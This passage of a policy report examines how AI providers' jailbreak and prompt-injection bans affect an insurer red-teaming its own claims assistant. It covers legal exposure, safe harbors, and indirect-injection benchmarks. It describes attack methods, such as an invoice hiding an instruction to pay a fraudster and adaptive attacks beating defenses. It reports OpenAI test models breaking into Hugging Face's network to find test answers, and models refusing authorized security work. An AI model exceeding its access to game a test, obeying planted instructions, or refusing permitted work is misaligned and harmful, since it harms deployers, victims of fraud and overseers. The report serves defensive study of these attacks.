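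Two 2026 texts from the U.S. House of Representatives show Congress's interest in outside scrutiny. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated 22 July, includes "Independent Evaluation" in its full name. Rules like these could let auditors examine developers without changing what a customer may do. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report wrongdoing by their own employer.

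| Proposal or text | Who makes the promise | Who gains protection | Does it cover suspensions? | Would it help the insurer's red team? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Model developers | Good-faith researchers | Yes | Unclear for lawsuits, unlikely for suspensions |
| HackerOne | Any company that adopts it | Good-faith testers of that company's AI systems | Not explicitly | Only if the provider adopts it |
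| European Commission | Developers that sign the code | Outside evaluators the developer selects | Yes | No |
| Brundage and colleagues | Developers or lawmakers | Good-faith researchers and auditors | Yes | Possibly, though the paper focuses on audits of developers |

### Could attackers use it as cover?

One objection to a safe harbor is that a criminal could open an account, put a simple chat window on top of a model and claim to be testing a product. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor protects only people who obey the law and the disclosure rules, so it would not protect real attackers. This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because a provider loses little by waiting until a case reaches court to find out whether someone acted in good faith.

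The case for a safe harbor is less convincing for account suspensions, because a provider that suspects an attack has to act before it knows the facts. If it had promised never to suspend testers, an attacker might get several more hours of access by claiming to be one. A promise to restore testers' access quickly is safer, since the provider can still stop traffic that looks dangerous. The provider could also limit the promise to businesses whose identity it has checked, and exclude requests for help with weapons or crime, which a criminal could otherwise present as tests of a fake product.

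Klyman and colleagues go further and argue that safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries will find the same flaws anyway. That's too strong, since a careless tester could leak a jailbreak before an adversary finds it. The 2024 paper more cautiously predicts that the benefits will outweigh the risk of misuse, but calls for more evidence on the trade-off.

### Who decides what counts as good faith?

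A safe harbor gives testers little protection if the company offering it can decide afterwards that they acted in bad faith. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" made this its main criticism of Anthropic's and Meta's policies in 2024. HackerOne defines good faith in its safe harbor text but doesn't name anyone to settle disputes. It also advises researchers to ask before doing anything the definition may not allow, which brings back some of the delay a safe harbor is supposed to avoid.

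Rules for deployers can rely much less on motive. A reviewer can check whether the insurer owned the product, wrote a plan before the test and used invented customers. These facts are easier to establish than motive, and a fraudster attacking someone else's assistant couldn't produce them, though they don't prove good intentions.

### The cost of checking testers

Providers also object to the extra work. Their staff would have to read registrations, investigate flagged accounts and hear appeals, and a popular provider might receive many requests. Longpre and colleagues would pass much of this work to universities and nonprofits, and expect them to help in exchange for wider access. That seems plausible for academic research, but a university has no obvious reason to vouch for an insurer's security team.

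The provider, however, already knows the insurer as a customer. It could store each customer's test plan and read it only if its systems flagged the account. This would take much less work than approving every test in advance, though small or new customers would probably still need some checking.

### Do rules for researchers suit a paying customer?

The 2024 proposal covers "public interest" research by outsiders on models that are already available. It is meant to help people without ties to the developer find flaws and, in time, tell the public. The insurer tests its assistant to avoid losing money, so it has a weak claim to a safe harbor if the reason for having one is that the public learns about dangerous models.

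Definitions of good faith vary in how well they suit the insurer. HackerOne's requires testers to use their results mainly to improve the safety of the system or its users, which the insurer would do. They don't have to be academics, publish their results or work for free. But according to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy protects testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a flaw to report, and only the steps needed to show that the flaw exists. The insurer also wants to measure how often an attack works and decide whether to release its product, so its normal testing might not qualify.

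Commercial motive can also matter in US criminal law. Longpre and colleagues note that breaking technical locks on copyrighted works can be a crime if someone does it willfully for commercial advantage or financial gain. A prosecutor probably wouldn't use this against an insurer for testing its own chatbot, but the insurer's lawyers would still want the provider to authorize the tests in writing.

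The insurer has a different claim to protection because it is responsible for what the assistant does. So a provider should probably put its promise to deployers in the customer contract and keep a separate safe harbor for outside researchers. The insurer could then keep its ordinary test results private, while a researcher who found a dangerous flaw in the model could eventually publish it.

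## Whether the bans discourage legitimate testing

Providers have warned and suspended people who tested AI models in good faith, and some researchers have narrowed their work to avoid trouble. There is much less evidence about companies that test their own products. Most of the documented cases involve independent researchers or security specialists. Many recent cases concern models that refused to help with security work, rather than bans on attacking the model.

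### Researchers who lost accounts or received warnings

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over public interest research, and that Midjourney had done so most often. Longpre's team withheld most details to protect the suspended researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't tell how many researchers lost access, what they had tested or whether they got their accounts back.

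The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist who was testing whether Midjourney's image generator would reproduce other people's copyrighted work. Midjourney banned Southen twice after the first results came out. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. It also added a line to its terms threatening legal action or a permanent ban against users who "try to violate" intellectual property rights.

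The Copyright Office also discusses *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreaks on popular chatbots. The researchers lost access to Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, after repeated failed jailbreak attempts. They left Ernie out of their main study and ran only a small experiment on it. They reported no such trouble with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat or Google's Bard.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. Landymore reported in Futurism that people who tried to get the model to reveal its reasoning received emails threatening "loss of access". One of them was Marco Figueroa of Mozilla. According to 80 Level, he had been jailbreaking the model for research and complained of being "on the get banned list".

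A ban can change what people study even if the provider never enforces it. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who waited for someone else to go first, or who chose safer topics, such as text rather than images or tool use. Some shared their findings only with close contacts because they didn't know what they were allowed to publish.

These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they can't show how common such caution is. The authors point out that everyone they spoke to had chosen to do safety research, which leaves out anyone the terms had put off completely. The true effect could therefore be larger than they saw. But the authors were campaigning for a safe harbor and may have heard most from people with complaints.

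Supporters of a safe harbor also cite the 2024 open letter in favor of one. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024), a group that included some of the safe harbor paper's authors, told the Copyright Office that the number of signatures showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The letter shows that many people were worried, but not how many of them dropped a project.

### Security specialists whom the models refused to help

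Most of the complaints from 2026 come from people who wanted to use a model to examine other software. The model's safeguards treated their work as an attack, even though they weren't trying to jailbreak the model.

The best-documented case began when OpenAI tested the hacking skills of two of its own models with their safety filters off. According to Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the models broke into the network of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's security team had 17,600 log entries to investigate. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that the team asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyze the attackers' commands and code, and the models largely refused. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download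 and run on their own computers.

TechTarget also reports that when the security company ExtraHop asked AI agents to investigate an attack on a Windows flaw, many models refused and one major model never helped. A group of 15 security vendors has proposed a design that lets products switch models when one refuses a request, and Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, advises companies to track how often their models refuse. Vendors that sell model-switching products have a commercial reason to emphasize the problem, but Hugging Face was dealing with a real break-in.

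Firms that test software security have had similar trouble. Antipov's *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes models that refuse to analyze a flaw even when the software's owner has authorized the work. The same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, even for users the provider has verified. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said the refusals matter because it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. An employee of a company that makes smartphone components said that the model stopped working as soon as it detected a security task.

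Others were less bothered. Some researchers told reporters they used AI only for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar code, and found the vulnerabilities themselves. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense, a company that deals in software exploits, said his colleagues preferred local models for their most sensitive work anyway, because they didn't want to send an outside service an unknown flaw that can be worth millions of dollars.

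These cases are good evidence that safeguards obstruct legitimate security work, but weaker evidence about bans on jailbreaking, because models would still refuse to analyze an exploit even if the provider lifted its ban. The insurer might get the same refusals if it asked a model to write hostile messages for its tests, but it could use an open-weight model instead, as Hugging Face did.

An academic who fears losing an account can study an open-weight model instead, and Longpre and colleagues say this is one reason so much research has concentrated on Meta's Llama models. An insurer testing an assistant that runs on Claude doesn't have this option, because attacks on Llama won't establish whether the assistant is safe.

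### What Amazon's discovery did to Anthropic's customers

A jailbreak can also lead to restrictions that affect people who had no part in finding it. In June 2026, Amazon found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to write proofs of concept, short programs that demonstrate a software flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the US government then restricted access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, reportedly prompted by a call from Amazon's chief executive and by concerns about Chinese access to Mythos. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter of protest. One signatory, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had seen a copy of the findings, described the prompts as designed to support defensive work.

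Anthropic restored global access about two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody had suspended the tester, but the episode could still discourage testing. A company that depends on a model may hesitate to report a jailbreak if the report might lead the government to cut off access to it, and a provider may become more careful about whom it allows to test its models.

### Companies that test their own products

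The closest thing to a deployer's account is a blog post by a senior product engineer, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). The engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in a product they were working on. It found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer had run into the same problem before, when checking whether published attacks would work on their company's services.

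Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is meant for cases like this, but the engineer objected to its conditions. Applicants had to wait several business days, show an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention, and they might still be turned down. The post is one angry person's account, but it suggests that the paperwork alone puts off some people who would qualify.

A small company can get approval. In September 2026, Anthropic approved Fintable, a small software firm, in an email titled *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). Anthropic would no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work by default. The approval covered only one organization's account, so a team that used several accounts would have to apply for each one. Anthropic also warned that approved users might still see occasional blocks on legitimate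 work, and gave them a form for reporting mistakes.

Both cases concern companies that wanted Claude's help with security. The insurer needs to jailbreak an assistant it built, which no company did in either case.

| Tester | Group | What they were doing | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reid Southen | Independent researcher | Testing Midjourney for copied images | Midjourney banned several accounts | Finished the project with new accounts |
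| *Masterkey*'s authors | Independent researchers | Trying jailbreaks on Ernie | Baidu suspended access | Ran a smaller experiment |
| Marco Figueroa | Independent researcher | Jailbreaking o1-preview | OpenAI threatened to withdraw access | Unknown |
| Hugging Face | Security team | Investigating a break-in | Claude models largely refused | Switched to GLM-5.2 |
| ExtraHop | Security vendor | Investigating an attack on a Windows flaw in a lab | Many models refused | Got help from most models, but not all |
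| techtipsy | Product engineer | Securing the engineer's own product | Claude Code's safeguards stopped the work | Objected to the terms of the verification program |

There are several possible reasons why no suspension of a deployer has been documented. Providers may ignore tests by paying customers. Companies may settle suspensions privately, since few would want to announce that their supplier had cut them off. Or their lawyers may read the ban and stop the tests before they begin. OpenRouter offers to coordinate with providers so that they don't flag a customer's red-team account, which suggests that flagging is at least a realistic concern.

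The third explanation seems plausible for large, regulated companies. Southen could open another account after a ban, but an insurer's compliance department would be unlikely to approve of that. A rarely enforced rule may therefore discourage a cautious company more than an individual researcher, although nobody has shown how often this happens.

### Signs that testing continues

Researchers have published many attacks on commercial models, which suggests that the bans have not stopped most testing. The record before the U.S. Copyright Office included studies that tried hostile prompts on ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, and one that used OpenAI's platform to show how further training can weaken a model's safeguards. The Office found no apparent adverse effects on this research. Longpre and colleagues cite dozens of studies of released models and acknowledge that OpenAI's enforcement was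 "often lax", though many researchers were nervous about testing its models.

Testing has also become a business. Anthropic hires outside companies to attack its safeguards, and HackerOne runs programs in which clients pay people to find flaws in their AI systems. Microsoft and Nvidia give away tools, PyRIT and garak, that automatically send a model many hostile prompts.

All this is strong evidence that the bans haven't shut testing down. It's less helpful for judging how much more testing there would be without them, because we can't tell from published studies how many others were never started. Much of the paid work is also done with the provider's permission, and the published studies come mainly from academics, who usually have no live product that depends on their account.

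The bans probably discourage some independent research and redirect some of it to open-weight models, but researchers have still done a large amount of work on commercial models. The main reason to think the bans deter deployers from testing is what deployers could lose.

### The risk of losing the account

Suspension is the most likely serious consequence, because a provider can impose it without going to court. A researcher may lose fees and have a paper delayed. If the insurer runs its tests and its claims assistant on the same account, a suspension would leave customers unable to use the assistant. A separate test account would help, but the provider may suspend both accounts if it believes the company is abusing its service.

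According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals in that period and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. In the previous six months, about 3% succeeded (1,700 of 52,000).

The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic was making more mistakes, that its reviewers had become more generous, or that more people with good cases were appealing. Anthropic doesn't break these figures down by reason, so they don't show how many of the accounts belonged to testers, or even to businesses. Some appeals succeed but most fail, so an insurer shouldn't count on getting its account back that way, particularly if it did break the rule.

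### The risk of a lawsuit over the contract

An unauthorized jailbreak may breach the customer's contract, and the provider could sue for its losses, but these would usually be small. For example, the provider loses almost nothing if a tester gets the assistant to insult a colleague. Suing a paying customer would also be bad for business.

The danger is greater if a test hurts someone else. Suppose the insurer's tester obtains real medical records, and the patient sues both the insurer and the provider. The provider may then hold the insurer to its promise to cover such claims, and some contracts put no cap on what the insurer would owe. The provider might also learn from the lawsuit about months of unauthorized tests.

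### Could a forbidden jailbreak be a computer crime?

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, or to exceed authorized access and obtain information. Companies can also sue under it, usually if they have lost at least $5,000. If breaking a provider's terms counted as exceeding authorized access, an insurer's routine security test could be a federal crime.

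The US Supreme Court made it much harder to argue that breaking a service's terms of use violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when it decided *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his own login to search a license plate database for money, which his department's rules forbade. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database even though his purpose was improper. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. The majority worried that the government's broader reading would make criminals of millions of people who break workplace rules or websites' terms.

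A customer with a valid API key is in a similar position to Van Buren. The provider lets the insurer send messages to the model, and a hostile message normally doesn't give the insurer access to off-limits files. The insurer has a better motive than Van Buren did, but the ruling doesn't depend on motive.

The protection has limits. The Court did not decide whether a contract, as well as a technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits. A test would be much harder to defend if it extracted another company's data from the provider's servers or continued after a suspension. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the law by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. An insurer that was told to stop and opened a new account, as Southen did, would be taking a real legal risk.

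### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. It also said that violating an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough on its own for federal charges.

The policy's definition of research, which Longpre and colleagues quote, covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". The tester must try to avoid harming anyone and use the results primarily to promote security or safety. The insurer's document with a hidden instruction to pay seems to fit this definition, since an assistant that sends money to a stranger has a security flaw. The attempt to get another customer's details seems to fit too.

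The policy less clearly covers the insult test, because a chatbot that abuses people is a bad product but not obviously an insecure one. Tests for discrimination or false medical advice raise the same problem. HackerOne doubts that the policy covers all AI research and has pressed the department to explain how it applies to AI systems, CyberScoop reports.

Even where the policy applies, it only guides federal prosecutors, so a provider can still sue or close an account. Prosecution was already unlikely for an insurer with a contract and a written test plan, so the policy mainly helps outside researchers who have neither.

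### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The government considers requests for exemptions every three years. Jonathan Weiss requested one for research into bias in generative AI models, and HackerOne and others asked to extend it to other harmful outputs.

The request had support within the government. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner both wrote to stress the value of such research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, backed an exemption in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024). Opponents, including groups representing app developers and the makers of DVD copy protection, argued that the proposed exemption was too broad and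 that companies' terms of use were the real obstacle.

The Copyright Office recommended a refusal, and the Federal Register (2024) published the final rule on 28 October. But the Office examined three barriers that researchers had described and concluded that the law probably doesn't forbid what testers do, so its reasoning mostly favors them.

The first was the need for an account. Breaking into a login system could violate section 1201, but researchers were using valid passwords and keys. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials isn't circumvention, even if the user lacks permission.

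Another was the limit on how many requests a user may send. The Office didn't think such limits control access to a copyrighted work in the sense the law requires. Researchers also often handled the limits by waiting longer between requests, which is closer to obeying them than evading them.

The last barrier was the model's safeguards, including filters, system prompts and safety training. The Office reasoned that a lock, in the law's sense, needs something like a key, while an almost endless variety of ordinary prompts will get past a model's safeguards. It also saw no evidence that a system processes a jailbreak differently from any other prompt. A jailbreak may defeat the purpose of a safeguard without disabling it as a technical measure.

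NTIA disagreed on one point, arguing that using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt that the model has been trained to keep secret would be circumvention. This should rarely affect a deployer that tests its own product, because the law applies only to people who act without the copyright owner's authority. The insurer, for example, wrote its assistant's system prompt.

The Office attributed the obstacles to "contractual terms of service and their enforcement by the platforms", so an exemption from copyright law would not have removed any of them. This finding supports the advocates of a technical safe harbor, who had argued that a promise not to sue was not enough. The Office was less convinced that fear of copyright law had stopped research, because the evidence included no specific examples of projects that researchers had avoided or dropped for that reason.

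Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said that the refusal was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Office suggested that Congress might want to act, and invited researchers to take part in the next round, due to finish in 2027, if they could show that section 1201 was holding them back. Its analysis doesn't bind the courts, and the Office repeatedly described the evidence before it as thin, but a provider that sued over a jailbreak under section 1201 would have to explain why the Office was wrong.

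### Testers in the United Kingdom

British law gives testers less reassurance. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offense by using a computer to access programs or data that they know they have no authority to access. The basic offense carries up to two years in prison. As passed, the Act contains no defense for good-faith research, and campaigners have long asked Parliament to add one.

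Authority has to come from someone entitled to control the access. The insurer can therefore authorize an attack on its own database, but perhaps not on the provider's model. A paying customer could argue that the provider gave it access to the model and that it only broke a rule about how to use it. That argument is reasonable, but British courts haven't adopted the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Van Buren*. In a 1999 case about an employee of a credit card company, the House of Lords held that permission to view some customers' accounts did not extend to other accounts of the same kind.

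A tester who has read a clear ban on jailbreaking may find it harder to claim an honest belief that the test was authorized. A prosecution over an insurer's test of its own assistant still seems very unlikely, but an outside testing firm has more reason to worry because its employees could face charges personally. The firm should ask to see written permission from both the provider and the insurer before testing begins.

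## Attacks typed by users and attacks hidden in documents

A fraudster who wants money from the insurer's claims assistant can type a false story into the chat or hide an instruction in a document that the assistant will read. Usage terms give the provider some power over people who type in the chat, because they use the product and can lose access to it. Someone who hides an instruction in a document may never open the chat and may have no account with the insurer or the provider.

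### How a document can carry commands

A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to work on as a single stream of text. When a customer emails a claim, the insurer's software combines the insurer's instructions, the email and the text of any attachment into one prompt. Developers can mark where each part begins, and they train models to give the deployer's instructions priority over anything in a document. But training only makes a model likely to follow those marks, and *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) explains that the model may still treat text from an untrusted source as a command.

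Suppose a fraudster emails the insurer a repair invoice containing an extra sentence that a person wouldn't notice. The sentence tells the assistant to approve the claim and pay a certain bank account. The insurer's software extracts all the text from the invoice and adds it to the prompt. If the attack works, the model treats the sentence as one of its instructions and sends a request to the payment tool instead of assessing the claim. The tool checks only what the insurer programmed it to check, such as the amount, and sends the money.

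The attack can fail at several points. A filter may catch the hidden sentence, or the model may ignore it. Even if the model follows it, the payment tool may block a payment to an account that doesn't belong to the policyholder.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker only has to place content somewhere an agent will read it, such as a web page, an email or a database record. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks.) The attacker doesn't even have to choose a victim, because an email with a hidden instruction can go to a thousand inboxes and work on every vulnerable assistant that summarizes it.

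### From research papers to Microsoft Copilot

Greshake and colleagues introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in 2023. Other researchers then built benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) to measure how often it works. The survey reports attack success rates above 60% across leading models on two of them, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench. It also cites a study of programming assistants, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, in which 50–80% of attacks succeeded.

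AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, gives agents realistic tasks, such as handling email and making bank transfers, with hostile instructions planted in the data they read. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) describes its attacks as inserting those instructions through fixed templates. Fixed templates make models easy to compare, but a model that has learned to recognize them may still be vulnerable to new attacks.

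In 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and files to answer employees' questions. An attacker could send an employee an email, and Copilot might later read it while answering an unrelated question and leak internal information. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak as proof that indirect injection can steal data without any action by the victim. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. The attacker would have needed the employee's email address but not a Copilot account, so Microsoft might have had no account to suspend.

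Cross also quotes an IBM estimate that prompt injection breaches cost $5.89 million each on average. Because this is an average for data breaches, it is a poor guide to what an insurer could lose through a tool that issues small payments, but it may be a better guide if the same assistant can search customers' medical records.

### What the success rates measure

Published success rates for indirect injection range from 0% to over 90%, largely because they measure different things. A rate may be the chance that a single attempt succeeds or the chance that at least one of many does. The tests may also leave out defenses that a company adds around the model.

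*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of text in a simulated task, such as a marketing email in an inbox that an assistant had to check. There, the participant had to make the assistant mark another email, about an important contract deadline, as read and leave it out of its summary.

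Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model's final reply also hid from the user what the model had done. An insurer that tests its assistant should therefore check the payment records as well as the chat, because the assistant might pay a fraudster and then write a normal summary of the claim.

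Participants could see the conversation before they wrote the attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real fraudster would usually lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. An attacker who can send a second email after seeing the reply to the first might do better.

Opus 4.5 did much worse in another Gray Swan test. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, about nine times as often as in the competition. The competition's rate includes every failed experiment by every participant, whereas this test used attacks described as "very strong". Attackers succeeded 33.6% of the time with 10 attempts and 63% of the time with 100.

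If each attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^*n*, or 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rate for 100 attempts was only 63%, which suggests that some situations resist almost every attack while others fail easily. An insurer needs to know which kind of situation its own assistant presents, and it can't learn that from an average across other tasks.

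Attackers who adapt to a defense also do far better than those who reuse old attacks. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) cites research in which adaptive attacks got past eight defenses about half the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues defeated 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time. In the original tests of many of these defenses, attack success rates had been near zero. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models scored too well on the commonly used tests for those tests to reveal much. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, to find weaknesses that the tests missed.

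Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, shows how much the result depends on the attacker and the task. Fable 5.1's added defenses include probes, which check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test used auto mode, a stronger combination of defenses that also blocks actions that look dangerous.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Success without added defenses | Success with added defenses |
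|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed collection of attacks | Up to 15 | 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
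| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 110 scenarios |

The claims assistant most resembles the tool-use scenarios in Gray Swan's collection. In those, attacks on Fable 5.1 had a 0.0% success rate even after 15 attempts, so an insurer that builds on Claude has some reason for confidence. But the choice of model matters a great deal. Across the whole collection, attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, succeeded 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts, and attacks on most of the others succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time.

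The collection contains attacks that people had written for other models, but for the coding tests Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it would later face. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because real attackers rarely know the target so well and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. A fraudster can send the insurer 200 doctored invoices only if nobody notices the first few. But a patient one could space them out, or learn from an accomplice how the assistant works.

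In the stronger coding test, Anthropic's cyber safeguards redirected about 64% of requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against people who misuse the model therefore seems to have left the product more exposed to planted instructions. The safeguards redirected under 10% of requests when the model used other tools, but a deployer still can't assume that the model it chose will read every document.

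A model's strengths also don't necessarily carry over to its successors. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all attacks in a coding test without added defenses. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt (57.1% with safeguards). By September, Fable 5.1 showed almost the opposite pattern, although it faced a different attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks after Fable 5.1's, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. However, it also reports that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

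Even a 0% success rate applies only to the attacks that were tested. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode and claims it works about 80% of the time. Anthropic measured its 0% rate in a different product, Claude Cowork, using attacks first developed against Opus 4.7. Both figures may well be right, but the insurer can't rely on either because its product differs from both.

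### Who has accepted the rules?

A usage policy binds people through a contract, and a fraudster who emails an invoice to an insurance company hasn't accepted Anthropic's terms. Read literally, Anthropic's policy might still cover the fraudster, since the invoice ends up as input to Claude, but Anthropic would usually have no idea who they were.

A usage policy has more force against people who use the product directly than against people who hide attacks in documents. Anthropic can close an abusive customer's account, and it forbids anyone it has banned from returning through another account. Cohere requires deployers to hold the users of their applications to rules substantially similar to its own. An insurer that built a chatbot on Cohere's models would therefore have to include such rules in the chatbot's terms. The rules would apply to a policyholder who tried to jailbreak the chatbot,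 but not to a garage that hid an instruction in a repair bill that an honest policyholder then forwarded to the insurer.

The difference between typed and hidden attacks is less sharp in practice, because many of the people who send documents to an insurer are its own customers. A policyholder who hides an instruction in a document risks losing the claim and the insurance. A garage that does this risks prosecution for fraud. But these deterrents come from the insurer and the criminal law, and the AI provider's terms add little to them.

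The insurer does have an account to lose, and the hostile text reaches the provider through that account. Anthropic also makes users responsible for keeping the agents they deploy within its policy, including when those agents act through tools. If a planted instruction makes the assistant send someone's medical records to a stranger, Anthropic could argue that the insurer failed in that duty, even though the insurer is also a victim. Anthropic would have good reason to be lenient, but the requirement has no exception for agents that outsiders have manipulated.

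To find out whether its assistant would do this, the insurer has to plant a document itself. Its tester would be acting deliberately, through an account whose owner has accepted the terms. The rule against prompt injection therefore applies much more clearly to the insurer's test than to the criminal attack it simulates.

### Does a planted document "instruct" the model?

Anthropic's clause on bypassing guardrails gives the example of instructing the model to produce harmful outputs. It is unclear whether that describes the insurer's test with a hidden instruction to pay.

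The insurer would have a weak argument that its tester doesn't instruct the model. The tester only sends an invoice to a mailbox, and the insurer's software later passes the text to Claude, but the hidden sentence is still a command that the tester wrote for the model to obey. The clause also names prompt injection, a term security researchers routinely use for planted text. The insurer would have a much better defense if an employee had unknowingly forwarded somebody else's doctored invoice, because the clause requires intent.

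It is harder to decide whether the output is harmful. In this test, the relevant output is the model's request to the payment tool. A request that names a criminal's bank account leads to a theft, but if the same request names the insurer's own test account, nobody loses any money, and the insurer can reasonably call it harmless. Anthropic could respond that a request to pay a false claim is a harmful kind of output, whoever owns the account. The insurer has the better argument, since it has arranged the test so that no one can be hurt, but it would still be arguing about the word "harmful", which the policy does not define.

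It can avoid that argument by using a canary test, in which the planted instruction asks for something harmless and easy to detect. For example, a hidden sentence might ask the assistant to include an invented word in its summary of the claim. If the word appears, the assistant has followed text it should have ignored. Nobody could sensibly describe the word as a harmful output, so the test doesn't match Anthropic's example.

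The test may still break the general rule. Anthropic trains its models to resist planted instructions and runs probes to detect them in many of its products. A document that gets past these measures has arguably bypassed a guardrail, even if its only effect is an odd word in a summary. Anthropic could even argue that any text that diverts the model from its task interferes with the model's "capabilities", which the clause also protects, but this would stretch the clause to cover almost every trick a tester might try.

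The insurer's best reply is that it didn't intend to bypass any of Anthropic's safeguards. It wanted to know whether its assistant follows instructions in invoices, and it would have been glad if Anthropic's probes had caught this one. But Anthropic might not accept that reply, because the insurer's team deliberately wrote a document that could succeed only if the model's defenses failed. Using a harmless instruction strengthens the insurer's position, but it still needs permission.

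A canary test helps less where harm isn't part of the rule, as on Google's enforcement page. Cohere's policy even prohibits activities that aim to "exploit a vulnerability", which fairly describes a canary test.

The insurer might also break Anthropic's rules by using Claude to prepare its test documents. Asking for a fake invoice might break the ban on creating falsified documents, which extends to financial records. Asking for a hidden instruction for an assistant that runs on another company's model might break the ban on circumventing the guardrails of other platforms. Both bans are in a section on fraud and abuse, so the insurer could argue that they don't cover honest testing, but it would be simpler to have a person write the documents.

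### Which attackers do the bans restrain?

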